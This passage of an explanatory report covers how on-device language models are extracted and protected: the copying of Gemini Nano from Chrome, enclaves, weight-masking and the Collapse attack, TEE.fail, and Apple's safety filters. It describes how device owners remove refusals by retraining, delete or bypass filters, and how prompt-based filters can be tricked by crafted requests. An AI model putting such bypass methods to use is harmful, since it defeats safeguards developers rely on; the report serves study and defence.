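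Running the copy was almost as easy, because Google's free program MediaPipe could load the file unchanged. Another upload, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, included code for a small web page with a text box and a button. Within weeks of the model's appearance in the test browser, anyone who put the page and the weights in the same folder could talk to the model outside Google's interface.

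Others wanted to move the model into the tools that hobbyists and researchers normally use, so they could run it on different hardware or train it further. This took much more work. Google had rounded most of the weights to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, and stored them with scale factors that restore their approximate size. If *q* is the stored value, from 0 to 15, and *s* is the scale for that row of weights, the weight is *s*(*q* − 8). For example, a stored value of 11 with a scale of 0.02 gives 0.06. A converter has to do this for billions of weights. It cannot recover the precision lost in rounding, so the converted file is larger but no more accurate.

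The first volunteer conversion, QuietImpostor's *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, took over seven hours on a computer with 32 GB of memory, and the result was faulty. QuietImpostor explained in *Oh man*, a discussion started by BoscoTheDog, that a bug had flattened the tables of weights into single long lists. A table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, for example, became a list of about 4.2 million numbers. No numbers were missing, but software that needed a table could not use the list. QuietImpostor later published a corrected version, *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, which took a minute at most to convert, and credited two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with fixing the code.

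The sizes of the model's tables show that Chrome had the larger of the two versions of Gemini Nano that Google had announced, which have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. The writer at Browsertech Digest could not tell which one Chrome used, and the file size was little help because the smaller model at 8 bits per weight and the larger one at 4 bits would both take up about 1.7 GB. But a conversion script in the *Oh man* discussion lists the size of each kind of table. The tables add up to about 85 million weights per layer, plus 525 million for the vocabulary. With 32 layers, the total is 3.24 billion, the same as Hugging Face displays for the converted model.

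The volunteers made other mistakes and left some questions unanswered. wave-on-discord at first took the file for a base model, one that only continues a text and has not been trained to follow requests, and warned that it would not be very coherent. A later note corrected this, saying that the model had received some instruction training. That left the purpose of a second, smaller file, an adapter, unexplained. It was probably one of the task-specific adapters that Google's engineers have since described. Participants in the *Oh man* discussion also wondered how to restore the model's ability to handle images and speech. They guessed at the missing components from Google's research papers, and one suggested that the adapter might be suppressing image output. Nobody in the discussion confirmed these guesses.

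The biggest gap was the code, because the converted files contained weights but no program to combine them in the right order. In *QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, Johntaber asked another volunteer to compress the corrected version for wider use, but the attempt failed because the configuration file did not name an architecture. The volunteer concluded that the code to run the model did not exist yet. QuietImpostor hoped to run the weights as if they belonged to Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models, which would have made new code unnecessary.

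This partly supports the distinction between reaching a model and recovering it. The original file always worked in Google's own software, so the missing code was an obstacle only to people who wanted to use the model elsewhere. It would probably be a smaller obstacle now, because current models are far better at programming than the AI the volunteers relied on in 2024 to repair their converter.

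Copies of the 2024 model were still online in July 2026. In January 2026, SanFengLee added another set of files under the name gemini-nano-from-chrome (*Upload 6 files*), and these were still available in June. Chrome's current file is more than twice the size of the original, so the 2024 copies are outdated, but they still run and Chrome updates can't change them.

### Licences and copyright

Unlike Google in 2024, Apple plainly discourages this kind of investigation in its licence, which prohibits decompiling, disassembling and reverse engineering its software. Simon therefore studied the large on-device model only from outside in October 2026. He copied no memory and left the Mac's built-in protections on. Apart from tracing file reads, he relied mainly on the system log and Apple's public commands.

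Simon did not read the model's weights, but by observing how the model counts text, he found that it divides words into tokens using the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model. He also found that Apple's catalogue lists a small helper model for 135 different uses.

The licence worked as intended on an author who publishes under his own name and wants to stay within the law. It gives Apple much less protection against anonymous people. In 2021 outsiders extracted NeuralHash, a model for recognising known images of child abuse, from Apple's operating systems. In 2025 a developer published decrypted copies of the safety rules that accompany Apple's language models. Either act might have breached the licence, but once the results were online, anyone could download them.

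Licences are more useful against companies, which have names, assets and customers to lose. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a Chinese seller of face-recognition models, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that let an app use its model offline on any number of devices. A cheaper licence, at $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices, required each device to check in with the seller first. With the offline licence, the seller could not tell how many devices were running the model or whether they were authorised to. Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases in which several companies' apps shared a single licence, including one used by 12 companies. Some of these may have had an innocent explanation, but so many cases suggest that copying a licence file was common. App developers typically shipped the file unprotected alongside the encrypted model, so a rival could use the model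 without extracting anything.

Copyright could in principle apply to people who never agreed to a licence, but it is unclear whether it covers weights. It protects human creative work, and a training program computes weights automatically. Trade secret law may not protect them either. American law generally allows people to reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully, unless a contract forbids it, and a company may struggle to call something secret after sending it to millions of computers in an unencrypted file. Encryption might give a company legal protection even if someone breaks it, because American law also prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. This would apply only if copyright covers the weights.

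The volunteers who shared Gemini Nano were unsure of their legal position. One, who made the converted copy *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, wrote that nobody knew which licence applied. Another, who posted the version with the web page, disclaimed any ownership and linked to Google's acceptable-use rules for its AI.

### Takedowns

A provider that finds its model online can ask the website to remove it. In the Hugging Face discussion *how to quantize to GGUF quantization*, one participant doubted that the Gemini Nano files were real, arguing that the site's staff would have deleted a genuine leak within half an hour.

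The files were real and stayed up for at least two years. Google may have decided they were not worth pursuing, or it may have had some copies removed while others survived. Their survival is consistent with either explanation, but it shows that neither the licence nor copyright has kept this model off one of the most obvious places to look for it.

Google would have had good reason to leave the copies alone. It already publishes the Gemma models, which anyone can download legally, so an extracted Gemini Nano offers few people anything they could not get elsewhere. A takedown would also draw attention to the files, and it would not remove the copies people had already saved. Hugging Face alone had more than one copy, since an earlier upload had the same title and instructions as the version with the web page.

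### Watermarks

A developer can watermark a model by adjusting its weights so that certain unusual inputs, such as photos with a small square in one corner, produce a particular wrong answer. An independently trained model would be very unlikely to give the same answers, so the developer can test a suspicious app by sending it these inputs and checking the replies, without opening the app or seeing the model's weights.

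Developers normally add a watermark during training, but many app developers lack the expertise, and a finished mobile model is not designed for further training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues built THEMIS so that an app store could add the watermark for them. The tool rebuilds the extracted model in an editable form and calculates directly which weights to change. If it has no suitable images, it generates some from a public dataset.

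In laboratory tests on image classifiers, the watermark worked more than 80% of the time. But according to Huang and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 12.76% when the tool had no list of the categories the model was meant to recognise. Few developers would accept that loss in an app for identifying skin cancer, which was one of the uses of the apps that THEMIS marked.

A thief can also interfere with the evidence that a model was stolen. Converting the model to another framework may change its responses slightly, and an app can alter images before they reach the model or report only part of its answer. The app still works for its users, but the owner's test may fail. Even a watermark that survives these changes is useful only if the owner suspects a particular app and can send it inputs.

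Huang, Zhang and colleagues accept that watermarking does not prevent theft. They call the theft of on-device models theoretically unsolvable without system-level protection such as a secure enclave, and propose watermarks for app stores to use until more phones support such protection.

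## Secure enclaves and masked weights

A secure enclave lets an app decrypt a model's weights in separate memory that the device's owner cannot read. Even someone who fully controls the main operating system cannot access this memory, so the owner can use the model without seeing its decrypted weights.

### How an enclave isolates memory

Most phones have Arm processors with an enclave technology called TrustZone, which divides the machine into a normal world and a secure world. Android and its apps run in the normal world. The secure world has its own tiny operating system and a few trusted programs, such as those that manage encryption keys. Each processor core is in either a normal or a secure state, and the hardware checks this state on every memory access. If a core in the normal state tries to access a secure region, the hardware blocks it, even if the request comes from Android's kernel.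 Software can enter the secure world only through a small monitor program, so an app can request a service from a trusted program but cannot read its memory.

Other chips can also read memory without going through the processor cores. An attacker who controlled Android could use one to copy the weights somewhere readable. TrustZone therefore labels every device in the phone as secure or non-secure and blocks the non-secure ones from accessing secure memory.

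The enclaves in server processors, such as Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, also encrypt their memory, so somebody who reads the memory chips directly sees only scrambled data. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so it offers less protection against people who take a phone apart.

### What attestation proves

A provider needs to know that it is sending its model to a real enclave, because an ordinary program could pretend to be one and keep the weights. Attestation lets the provider check this in four steps:

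1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code loaded into it.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and sends it to the provider.
4. The provider checks the signature against the certificate, and the fingerprint against the program it expects. If both match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, locked so that only this enclave can open it.

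Huang and colleagues describe Offline Model Guard, a phone system that checks the enclave before delivering the encrypted model and decrypts the model only inside the enclave.

A valid signature does not guarantee that the weights are safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's server enclaves, explains that attestation proves which code the chip loaded, not whether that code is correct. A program with a bug that leaks weights would still pass. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the signed report also contains no evidence of where the machine is or who can physically reach it. Attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, since anyone with a copy could sign a report for an enclave that does not exist.

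### Why language models fit badly into a phone's enclave

Phone makers designed their enclaves for small jobs, such as storing keys, and set aside a little secure memory for them when the phone starts. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), both from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured what happens when a language model runs inside one.

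Memory is one difficulty. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes up about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, and even the best-equipped phones have no more than 24 GB. Other programs can't use memory that is permanently reserved for the model. When Wu and colleagues reserved memory this way on a test board, a database program running alongside ran 43% slower.

The enclave could instead reserve memory only while the model is running, but this is slow. TrustZone typically protects at most eight regions of memory, and each must be contiguous. After a phone has been in use for a while, its free memory is scattered in small pieces, so the operating system first has to move other programs' data. Allocating 8 GB of contiguous memory took 6.44 seconds on the test board, compared with 0.56 seconds for the same amount in scattered pieces.

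The enclave also lacks a fast chip for the arithmetic. Phones have a neural processing unit (NPU) for this, but makers assign it permanently to the normal world, where ordinary apps use it for tasks such as recognising objects and retouching photos. A model in the enclave must run on the general-purpose cores. Wu and colleagues found that these cores took 30.06 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, while the NPU took 1.94 seconds. Wang and colleagues measured 164 seconds on the cores for a 512-token prompt, so a user would wait almost three minutes for the first word of the answer.

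### TZ-LLM: the whole model in the enclave

Wang and colleagues' system, TZ-LLM, first released in November 2025, keeps all the weights in secure memory and still uses the NPU. The weights are stored encrypted in ordinary flash storage, and the decryption key is itself encrypted with a hardware key that only the secure world can use.

The simplest version of this design would claim the memory, load the weights, decrypt them and then start computing. For Llama 3 8B, the preparation alone took 11.6 seconds. TZ-LLM hides most of that delay by claiming memory for the later layers and loading and decrypting their weights while the NPU works on the early ones. This works because a language model goes through its layers in the same order every time. After the answer, TZ-LLM frees memory from the last layer backwards, which keeps the secure region in one continuous block. If the phone has memory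 to spare, the early layers stay loaded so that the next answer can begin immediately.

Sharing the NPU between the two worlds takes more care. The software driver that operates it has about 60,000 lines of code, and a bug in any of them could open a way into the secure world if the driver ran there. TZ-LLM therefore leaves this driver in the normal world, where it continues to manage power and schedule jobs. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the secure world and does little more than start the enclave's jobs and collect the results. When the enclave's turn comes, the small driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If it gave access earlier, an attacker's job could still be running and could copy out the weights.

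The researchers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, an Arm single-board computer with 16 GB of memory, using four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with unprotected software that also loaded its weights from flash for each request. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly, differences that few users would notice.

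The delay is much larger when TZ-LLM is compared with an unprotected model that stays in memory. TZ-LLM took roughly 2.5 to 3.7 times as long to produce its first token for short chat messages, and 8% to 21% longer for longer prompts. A sparse model would also lose much of its advantage, because TZ-LLM loads every expert, including those not used for the prompt. Apple therefore couldn't use TZ-LLM for its 20-billion-parameter model without changing the design.

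Wu and colleagues' FlexServe instead handles the memory problem with a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that controls which memory the system can access. FlexServe can hide memory in small scattered pieces, so it doesn't have to move anything. On average, it produced the first token 2.44 times faster than a TrustZone version that also overlapped its work and used the NPU. Wang and colleagues had considered a hypervisor and rejected it because it slowed ordinary apps by 2% on average and by nearly 10% in the worst case. FlexServe reduces this slowdown by switching the hypervisor off when no protected model is running.

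FlexServe assumes that the phone starts up with a trustworthy operating system, which an attacker breaks into later. This fits malware on a locked phone, but it may not hold for an owner who has unlocked the phone to install their own operating system. A model's developer has the most reason to worry about such an owner.

### Masking the weights

Other designs put only part of the work in the enclave. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying inputs by large tables of weights, so a split design leaves that multiplication to an ordinary graphics chip or NPU and does the remaining steps in the enclave. Early versions, such as DarkneTZ, kept the most sensitive layers in the enclave and left the others readable.

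A split design can be considerably faster than running the whole model in the enclave. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) tested one on a desktop computer with an Intel enclave and a powerful NVIDIA graphics card. It generated 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 1.81 when the model ran entirely in the enclave and 17.40 when it ran entirely on the graphics card. The model was a version of Llama 2 cut down to four layers, so the ratios are more informative than the speeds.

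The enclave must mask any weights it sends to the ordinary chip. If *W* is a table of weights and *X* is the input, the enclave needs the product *XW*. It could add a table of random numbers *R* and send *W* + *R*. The chip would return *XW* + *XR*, and the enclave would subtract *XR*. This hides the weights very well, but computing *XR* takes as much work as computing *XW*, so the enclave might as well compute *XW* itself. A practical mask must take much less work to remove, so it needs some regular structure, which an attacker can look for.

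Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a paper from Tsinghua University, showed that the masks in seven published designs are all special cases of one formula:

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

Each letter stands for a table of numbers:

- *W* is the table of true weights.
- *S* is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. Adding it changes only a small share of the weights, about 0.002% in one design.
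- *L* is low-rank, meaning that all its columns are blends of the same few columns. Adding it can change every weight. But if *L* is a table of 1,536 rows and columns built from just two basic columns, the enclave can compute *XL* with 384 times fewer multiplications than *XW*.
- *D* is diagonal. Multiplying by it rescales each column by a secret number of its own.
- Π is a permutation, which shuffles the columns into a secret order.

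To recover *XW*, the enclave puts the columns of the chip's answer back in order, divides each by its secret number and subtracts *XS* and *XL*. Applying these operations repeatedly adds nothing fundamentally new, because any sequence of them simplifies to the same formula. For instance, two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle.

A two-column table shows the weakness of *D* and Π. Suppose the true columns are (3, 4) and (12, 5). The enclave doubles the first, triples the second and swaps them, so the ordinary chip receives (36, 15) and (6, 8). None of the original numbers is left, but rescaling a column does not change its direction, which here is the ratio between its two entries. The second entry is 1.33 times the first in both (3, 4) and (6, 8), and 0.42 times the first in both (12, 5) and (36, 15).

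Suppose the developer made this model by fine-tuning a public one, or training it further on private data. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the matching columns of the public model might be (3, 3.9) and (12, 5.2), with ratios of 1.30 and 0.43. Comparing the ratios shows that (6, 8) corresponds to the first public column and (36, 15) to the second, so the shuffle doesn't hide the columns' original order. Columns in real models have hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes a false match much less likely than in this small example.

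### The Collapse attack

The two masks that add numbers also leave the directions of columns largely exposed. The sparse mask changes so few entries that a column barely changes direction. The low-rank mask can change a column only along the few directions the mask is built from. Zhou and colleagues used these weaknesses in an attack they call Collapse, which produces a surrogate model that does the same job as the protected one. The attacker also needs the public base model and some training data, at most 1% of what the developer used.

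The researchers tried Collapse on five published masks and on the full formula, using four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models sorted images or sentences into categories, such as positive and negative reviews.

| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| The true weights | 91.1% |
| Masked weights, using Collapse | 90.0% to 90.6%, depending on the mask |
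| The public model only | 62.5% |
| Masked weights, used as they are | 39.6% to 41.1%, depending on the mask |

Masking therefore lowered the attacker's result by about one percentage point. The last row helps explain why the designers could believe the masks worked. An attacker who simply trained a model from the masked weights would do worse than one who ignored them.

All the tasks had a fixed set of answers, and a surrogate that sorts reviews correctly might still write poor text. The researchers also ran each combination only once. But when they checked the stages of the attack on one language model, they found that the attack had put every column back in order and recovered the low-rank mask almost perfectly. This makes it less likely that the high scores just reflect easy tasks.

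Many of these designs replace the mask periodically so that an observer cannot gather much information about any one mask. Zhou and colleagues found that this can help the attacker, because each new mask gives another view of the same weights, and several views together can reveal more than a single view does.

A stronger proposed mask blends the columns, so that each column visible to the chip mixes two or more originals. It also blends the rows. With both blended, no visible column has to point in the same direction as a column of the public model. Against this mask, Collapse produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about what an attacker could achieve without any of the private weights.

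With either the new mask or the best earlier one, processing one block of BERT-Base, a small 12-layer language model, took about 0.9 seconds. The graphics chip accounted for only about 5 milliseconds of that. The rest was spent applying and removing masks and moving data in and out of the enclave. This was an unoptimised research prototype, but a real product would also have to keep that overhead low, or the graphics chip would be idle most of the time.

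Zhou and colleagues tested the stronger mask only against the unmodified Collapse attack, which relies on the column directions that the mask was designed to hide. They did not build an attack adapted to the new mask, and they state that they offer no formal guarantee. The history of earlier masks also suggests caution. ArrowCloak, the strongest of them, appeared in 2025 in a paper that broke several of its predecessors, and Collapse broke ArrowCloak a year later.

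### Whether the attack would work on Apple's or Google's models

Collapse assumes that the developer fine-tuned a public model and that the attacker can work out which one. Both assumptions are realistic for most app developers, who cannot afford to train a language model from scratch. For example, a company that tuned Microsoft's open-weight Aion Instruct for its own app would fit them.

It is much less clear whether Apple's and Google's on-device models are based on public ones. Apple's large on-device model shares its vocabulary with Google's open-weight Gemma 3, but two models can share a vocabulary and have entirely different weights. The volunteers who extracted Gemini Nano hoped to run it in software written for Gemma 2, which would require a similar architecture but not the same weights. If the companies trained these models separately from any public one, an attacker would have no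 public columns to compare with the masked ones. Collapse could still remove the low-rank part of the mask, because it does this by comparing different views of the same weights, without the public model. But the attacker would be left with columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales.

A leak could also supply the missing base model. If Google had made a later Gemini Nano by training the 2024 version further, the copies on Hugging Face could serve as the public model. A company that switched to masking after years of shipping readable weights might get less protection than it expected, unless it also trained a new model from scratch.

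Another design, TEESlice, avoids masking secret weights. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the developer divides the model before training so that everything private ends up in small slices that fit in the enclave. The large part outside is a public model, so it doesn't need protection. This suits a developer adding a skill to an open-weight model, but it does not help a company that wants to keep the whole model secret.

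### Physical attacks

Enclaves are built to withstand hostile software, and their makers promise much less against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported TEE.fail, an attack on server enclaves, weeks after researchers had released two others. In *Poster*, a conference summary of TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe placing a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory to observe the data passing through. Their equipment used second-hand parts costing less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

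The data the researchers saw was encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so if the enclave writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An observer cannot decrypt the data but can recognise repeated values and may learn what they stand for. By watching an Intel processor sign an attestation report, the researchers recognised enough repeats to work out a secret key behind its attestation system. The machine was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust rating.

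An attacker with that key can sign attestation reports for enclaves that do not exist. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation check for protected graphics processors while running the work without protection. A model provider that relied on such a report would send its decryption key to the attacker. An attacker can keep using a stolen attestation key to fool providers until they stop trusting that chip, whereas reading a model out of an enclave takes effort each time.

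*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, to deterministic encryption, and says that fixing it requires new hardware. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot fix the problem on existing processors with an update. An older Intel enclave for personal computers did not have this weakness, because its encryption changed with every write. Intel gave up that defense when it expanded the memory an enclave could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. Without the expansion, a large language model would not fit inside.

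Intel and AMD do not intend their enclaves to stop physical attacks, and expect data centre operators to guard the machines. Guarding the machines does not prevent attacks carried out entirely in software, such as the one described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys.

Phone owners have physical access to their devices, so any owner with the skill can attempt the physical attacks that server makers exclude from their threat models. TZ-LLM and FlexServe exclude them too. Wang and colleagues mention the cold-boot attack, in which someone cuts the power and reads what remains in the memory chips. This threatens phones because TrustZone leaves memory unencrypted. They expect future Arm hardware to encrypt it, but TEE.fail suggests that this will help only partly if Arm's encryption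 also turns out to be deterministic.

TEE.fail, an attack on servers, would probably take more skill and better equipment to repeat on a phone. Server memory comes in modules that slot into a socket, which leaves room for an interposer, while a phone's memory is usually soldered in place, often directly on top of the processor. The added difficulty would deter nearly every phone owner, but if a developer ships the same weights on millions of phones, a single owner who extracts them could share them.

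### Large models on customers' premises

Providers have a stronger reason to use enclaves when they place their most capable models on hardware a customer controls. Banks, hospitals and governments often want the best models but cannot send their data to an outside company. Google lets them run Gemini in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. NVIDIA says this is available as a preview on its Blackwell graphics processors, with the same Confidential Computing protection that Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses in Google's data centres. Because the graphics processor is protected, the model can run at close to normal speed without masks. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported on December 2 that Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic are making a similar move.

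NVIDIA's announcement mostly stresses protection of the customer's data, promising that nobody, including the machines' operator, can see prompts or fine-tuning data. The Paypers adds that the same technology lets the model's owner guard it against unauthorised access and tampering. Protecting the model is a different task from protecting the customer's data. Companies developed confidential computing mainly so that customers could use a cloud without trusting its operator. When the model moves to the customer's building, the customer becomes the operator, and the provider now has to trust the hardware.

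This arrangement puts the machine in the hands of the person against whom chip makers promise the least protection. One response to TEE.fail has been to verify that a machine is in a well-guarded cloud data centre before trusting it. *Proof of Cloud* proposes doing this by combining the enclave's report with a second one signed by the cloud company. That check doesn't help here, because the machine is meant to run outside such a data centre. The provider could instead send its weights only to individual processors on a list it trusts, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. It could also require locked cabinets, cameras and inspections.

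A bank also differs from an anonymous phone owner in that it has signed a contract, the provider knows where its machines are, and a theft could cost it far more than the model was worth to it. The threat is more likely to come from a rogue employee or a foreign intelligence service than from the bank itself, and either could easily afford $1,000 of equipment. The model they would be stealing could also be worth much more than anything on a phone.

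Some companies are trying to standardise such controls. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it does not yet show that the idea works in practice.

### Enclaves in phones and browsers today

As of December 2026, no mass-market phone or browser appears to run its language model inside an enclave. In July, Huang and colleagues concluded that mobile systems still have no widely adopted way for developers to do it. The obstacle they describe is mainly coordination. Model formats, AI frameworks and several kinds of chip would all have to support the same protected path, but each phone maker currently arranges these differently. Wu and colleagues observe that existing phones keep the NPU in the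 normal world, which also suggests that phones don't run language models in enclaves, since a model would be very slow without the NPU.

The evidence is more direct for browsers. Volunteers ran Chrome's 2024 model from a plain copy of its file, which would have been impossible if the weights had been readable only in an enclave. Edge's current model is open-weight, so an enclave could not keep its weights secret. Apple does not publish its weights, and Simon's external measurements cannot show where on the chip they are decrypted. However, Apple has described its server protections at length, and it would probably have described similar protections on the iPhone if they existed.

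### What a perfect enclave would restore

If a phone had an enclave that never leaked, resisted physical attack and ran language models at full speed, the first of the six protections, secrecy of weights, would return almost completely. Like a customer of a hosted service, the phone's owner could collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, but could not copy the original model.

The provider would also regain control of its safety filters if it put them in the enclave with the model, where the owner could not delete them or read their rules. The enclave can't protect an answer after it leaves, though. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own system, malware in the normal world can still steal or alter an ordinary app's inputs and outputs. Such malware could erase a scam warning before it reached the screen.

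Query limits are hard to enforce in an enclave. The enclave could count requests and stop at a hundred a day, but it has to store the count somewhere that survives a restart. In TZ-LLM, the normal world manages all the files, so an owner could copy the file that holds the count, use up the day's allowance, then restore the copy and start again, even if the file was encrypted. To prevent this, the enclave would need a hardware counter that can only go up. It would also need a clock that the owner cannot change, or the owner could set the date forward to get a new allowance. Somebody with ten phones would still get ten allowances, because enclaves that work offline cannot combine their counts.

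An enclave would restore only part of the monitoring that a hosted service provides. It could look for suspicious patterns in one person's requests and lock that person out without sending the provider any data. This would work even offline and preserve more privacy than a server log. But the enclave could not detect a campaign spread over many devices, and its rules for detecting abuse would be only as recent as its last update. The provider would need reports from the enclave to learn about new kinds of misuse, and an owner could block those reports by disconnecting the device from the network.

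The same switch also stops the provider from correcting or withdrawing a model. An enclave keeps its current model until it receives an instruction to change it, and the owner controls which messages reach the enclave. The provider could get around this by requiring a new access pass from its server, for example every week. This would work because a perfect enclave would stop the owner from keeping a decrypted copy that needs no pass. The provider could then withdraw a faulty model from every phone within a week, or refuse to renew it until the owner installed the corrected version. But a phone that stayed offline for more than a week would lose its model, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

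## Safety filters that ship with the model

Without an enclave, the safety restrictions that come with a local model are on a machine its owner controls. How easily the owner can bypass a restriction depends on where the developer put it.

### Three places for a restriction

A developer that does not want its model to write phishing emails can train it to refuse, adjusting its weights on many such requests until a refusal becomes the most probable answer. The developer can also add a separate filter to check each request before the model processes it, or each answer before the user sees it. It can also restrict the interface, the set of commands that apps use to reach the model. An interface might offer a command for summarising text but none for writing it from scratch.

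A hosted user who meets one of these restrictions can do little except reword the request. A device holder has more options:

| Where the restriction is | What a device holder can do that a hosted user cannot |
|---|---|
| In the weights | Retrain the model so that it stops refusing |
| In a filter beside the model | Read the filter, edit it or delete it |
| In the interface | Go round it by running the weights in other software |

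Refusals trained into a model usually take the most skill to remove. They result from many weights acting together, so there is no single piece to delete, and retraining requires the weights in a suitable form. A filter is a separate file or program, so removing it can be much simpler. Restrictions in an interface affect only the people who use that interface. When volunteers ran the 2024 copy of Gemini Nano outside Chrome, in Google's MediaPipe, they bypassed any checks in Chrome's own code and kept only the behavior trained into the weights.

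### Apple's filters

Apple restricts its on-device model in all three places. In his October 2026 study of macOS 27, Simon found that apps send requests to a system service, which works with two separate processes. One runs the main language model. The other holds two safety models, a classifier and an image guard, with 300 million parameters each. Their names suggest that they screen the request. The safety models have their own, smaller token vocabulary, and Apple can update them without changing the main model. They take up 0.7 GiB of memory, about a third of the total Simon measured.

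The system log also lists a text sanitizer, a deny-list of output tokens and a set of safety settings for output, but not which process runs them. A deny-list normally sets the probability of each listed token to zero, so the software can never pick it as the next piece of an answer.

*Rotten Apples*, a study by the security conference organiser RSAC, examined an earlier version of Apple's system. An app makes a single call that runs the input filter, the model and the output filter in turn. If either filter detects unsafe content, the app receives an error instead of an answer. RSAC knew of no way to send the model a prompt without running the filters.

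Developers who tried the interface in 2025 test versions complained of constant errors. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on the Apple Developer Forums, one reported that more than half of the prompts for a camping app failed, even questions about purifying water. Another could not get the model to name the capital of France, although it answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next test version fixed that fault. For apps that summarise news, an Apple employee recommended a permissive setting that turns the filters off, but warned that the model might still refuse requests.

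In July 2026 a developer who had turned the filters off wrote on the Apple Developer Forums that the model still frequently declined to summarise political stories and rumours about Apple. These refusals probably come from training, since the filter was off. In another thread on the forums, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reported that on iOS 27 the permissive setting worked for plain text but not for answers in a structured data format, where the filter blocked a harmless sporting name.

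Apple also decides who can retrain the model. It let outside developers add their own adapters until macOS 27, and it still uses adapters for its own features. Simon guesses that an outside developer's adapter would break whenever the model was updated. An app developer therefore has little more freedom than the customer of a hosted service. A Mac's owner has much more freedom, because macOS lets owners switch off its built-in protections.

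### What Apple's files contained

Some of Apple's restrictions could be read without special effort. In August 2024 a Reddit user found a folder of built-in prompts, the written instructions that Apple's software adds to a user's text, in a test version of macOS 15.1. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) quotes one that instructed a language model to filter image requests by labeling each one safe or unsafe and listing which of 12 forbidden categories it fell into, including drugs, hate, self-harm and weapons. Willison expected the filter to be easy to trick. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is judging in the same form, so a cleverly worded request can interfere with the instructions.

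Another prompt governed Memories, which makes short films from a user's photos. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* reports that this prompt ruled out religious, political, violent and sexual content, along with anything sad or negative. Many of the instructions concerned quality more than safety. One limited message summaries to ten words, and another told the model not to make up facts. AppleInsider concluded that Apple mainly wanted to protect the people using these features, but that instructions alone could not guarantee that protection.

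Apple encrypted its later safety files, but in July 2025 a developer called BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, BlueFalconHD explained that Apple's system checks text against the rules in these files before it runs a safety model, so it can catch simple cases without loading the model. BlueFalconHD also tried phrases listed in the files through Apple's public tools and confirmed that the system blocked them. The safety model catches more, but BlueFalconHD said it was not easy to extract.

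Apple keeps separate lists for different features and regions. The lists contained slurs, words about death and the names of politicians, including Boris Johnson, Keir Starmer and Cyril Ramaphosa. The Chinese list had many sexual terms and some religious ones but little about politics. The Italian list included the names of most countries. Other rules corrected the capitalisation of Apple's product names. Some entries were plainly there for testing, such as "granular mango serpent" and a five-word phrase whose initials spell Xcode, Apple's programming tool.

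The words about death came from a list for summaries that a device produces unprompted, such as those of notifications, and were not an attempt to keep the subject from users. A participant in the Hacker News discussion suggested that Apple wanted people to learn of a death from the sender's own message, not from an AI summary. The list for summaries that users request had only two entries, a test phrase and the name of a racist doll. The same participant asked for summaries of texts about death and got them.

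The politicians' names fit a different aim, which is to avoid headlines about what Apple's AI had said or drawn. A participant in Tildes' *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters* noticed that the Danish list for suggested email replies contained translations of American phrases about race and immigration but lacked terms one would expect in Denmark. The participant took this as a sign that Apple cared only about American media, but a hurried translation could also explain it. The lists were also only the first check, so a subject missing from them might still trigger the safety model or a trained refusal.

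Word lists also block harmless text and miss harmful text. Hacker News commenters pointed out that the rules about death would match text about a client who "passed on" a proposal or a programmer executing a file, but didn't include a slang term for suicide common among teenagers. On the Apple Developer Forums, another developer found that Apple's sanitizer blocked a sound file named after a microphone, the sE Electronics SEX1S, because the product name contains "SEX".

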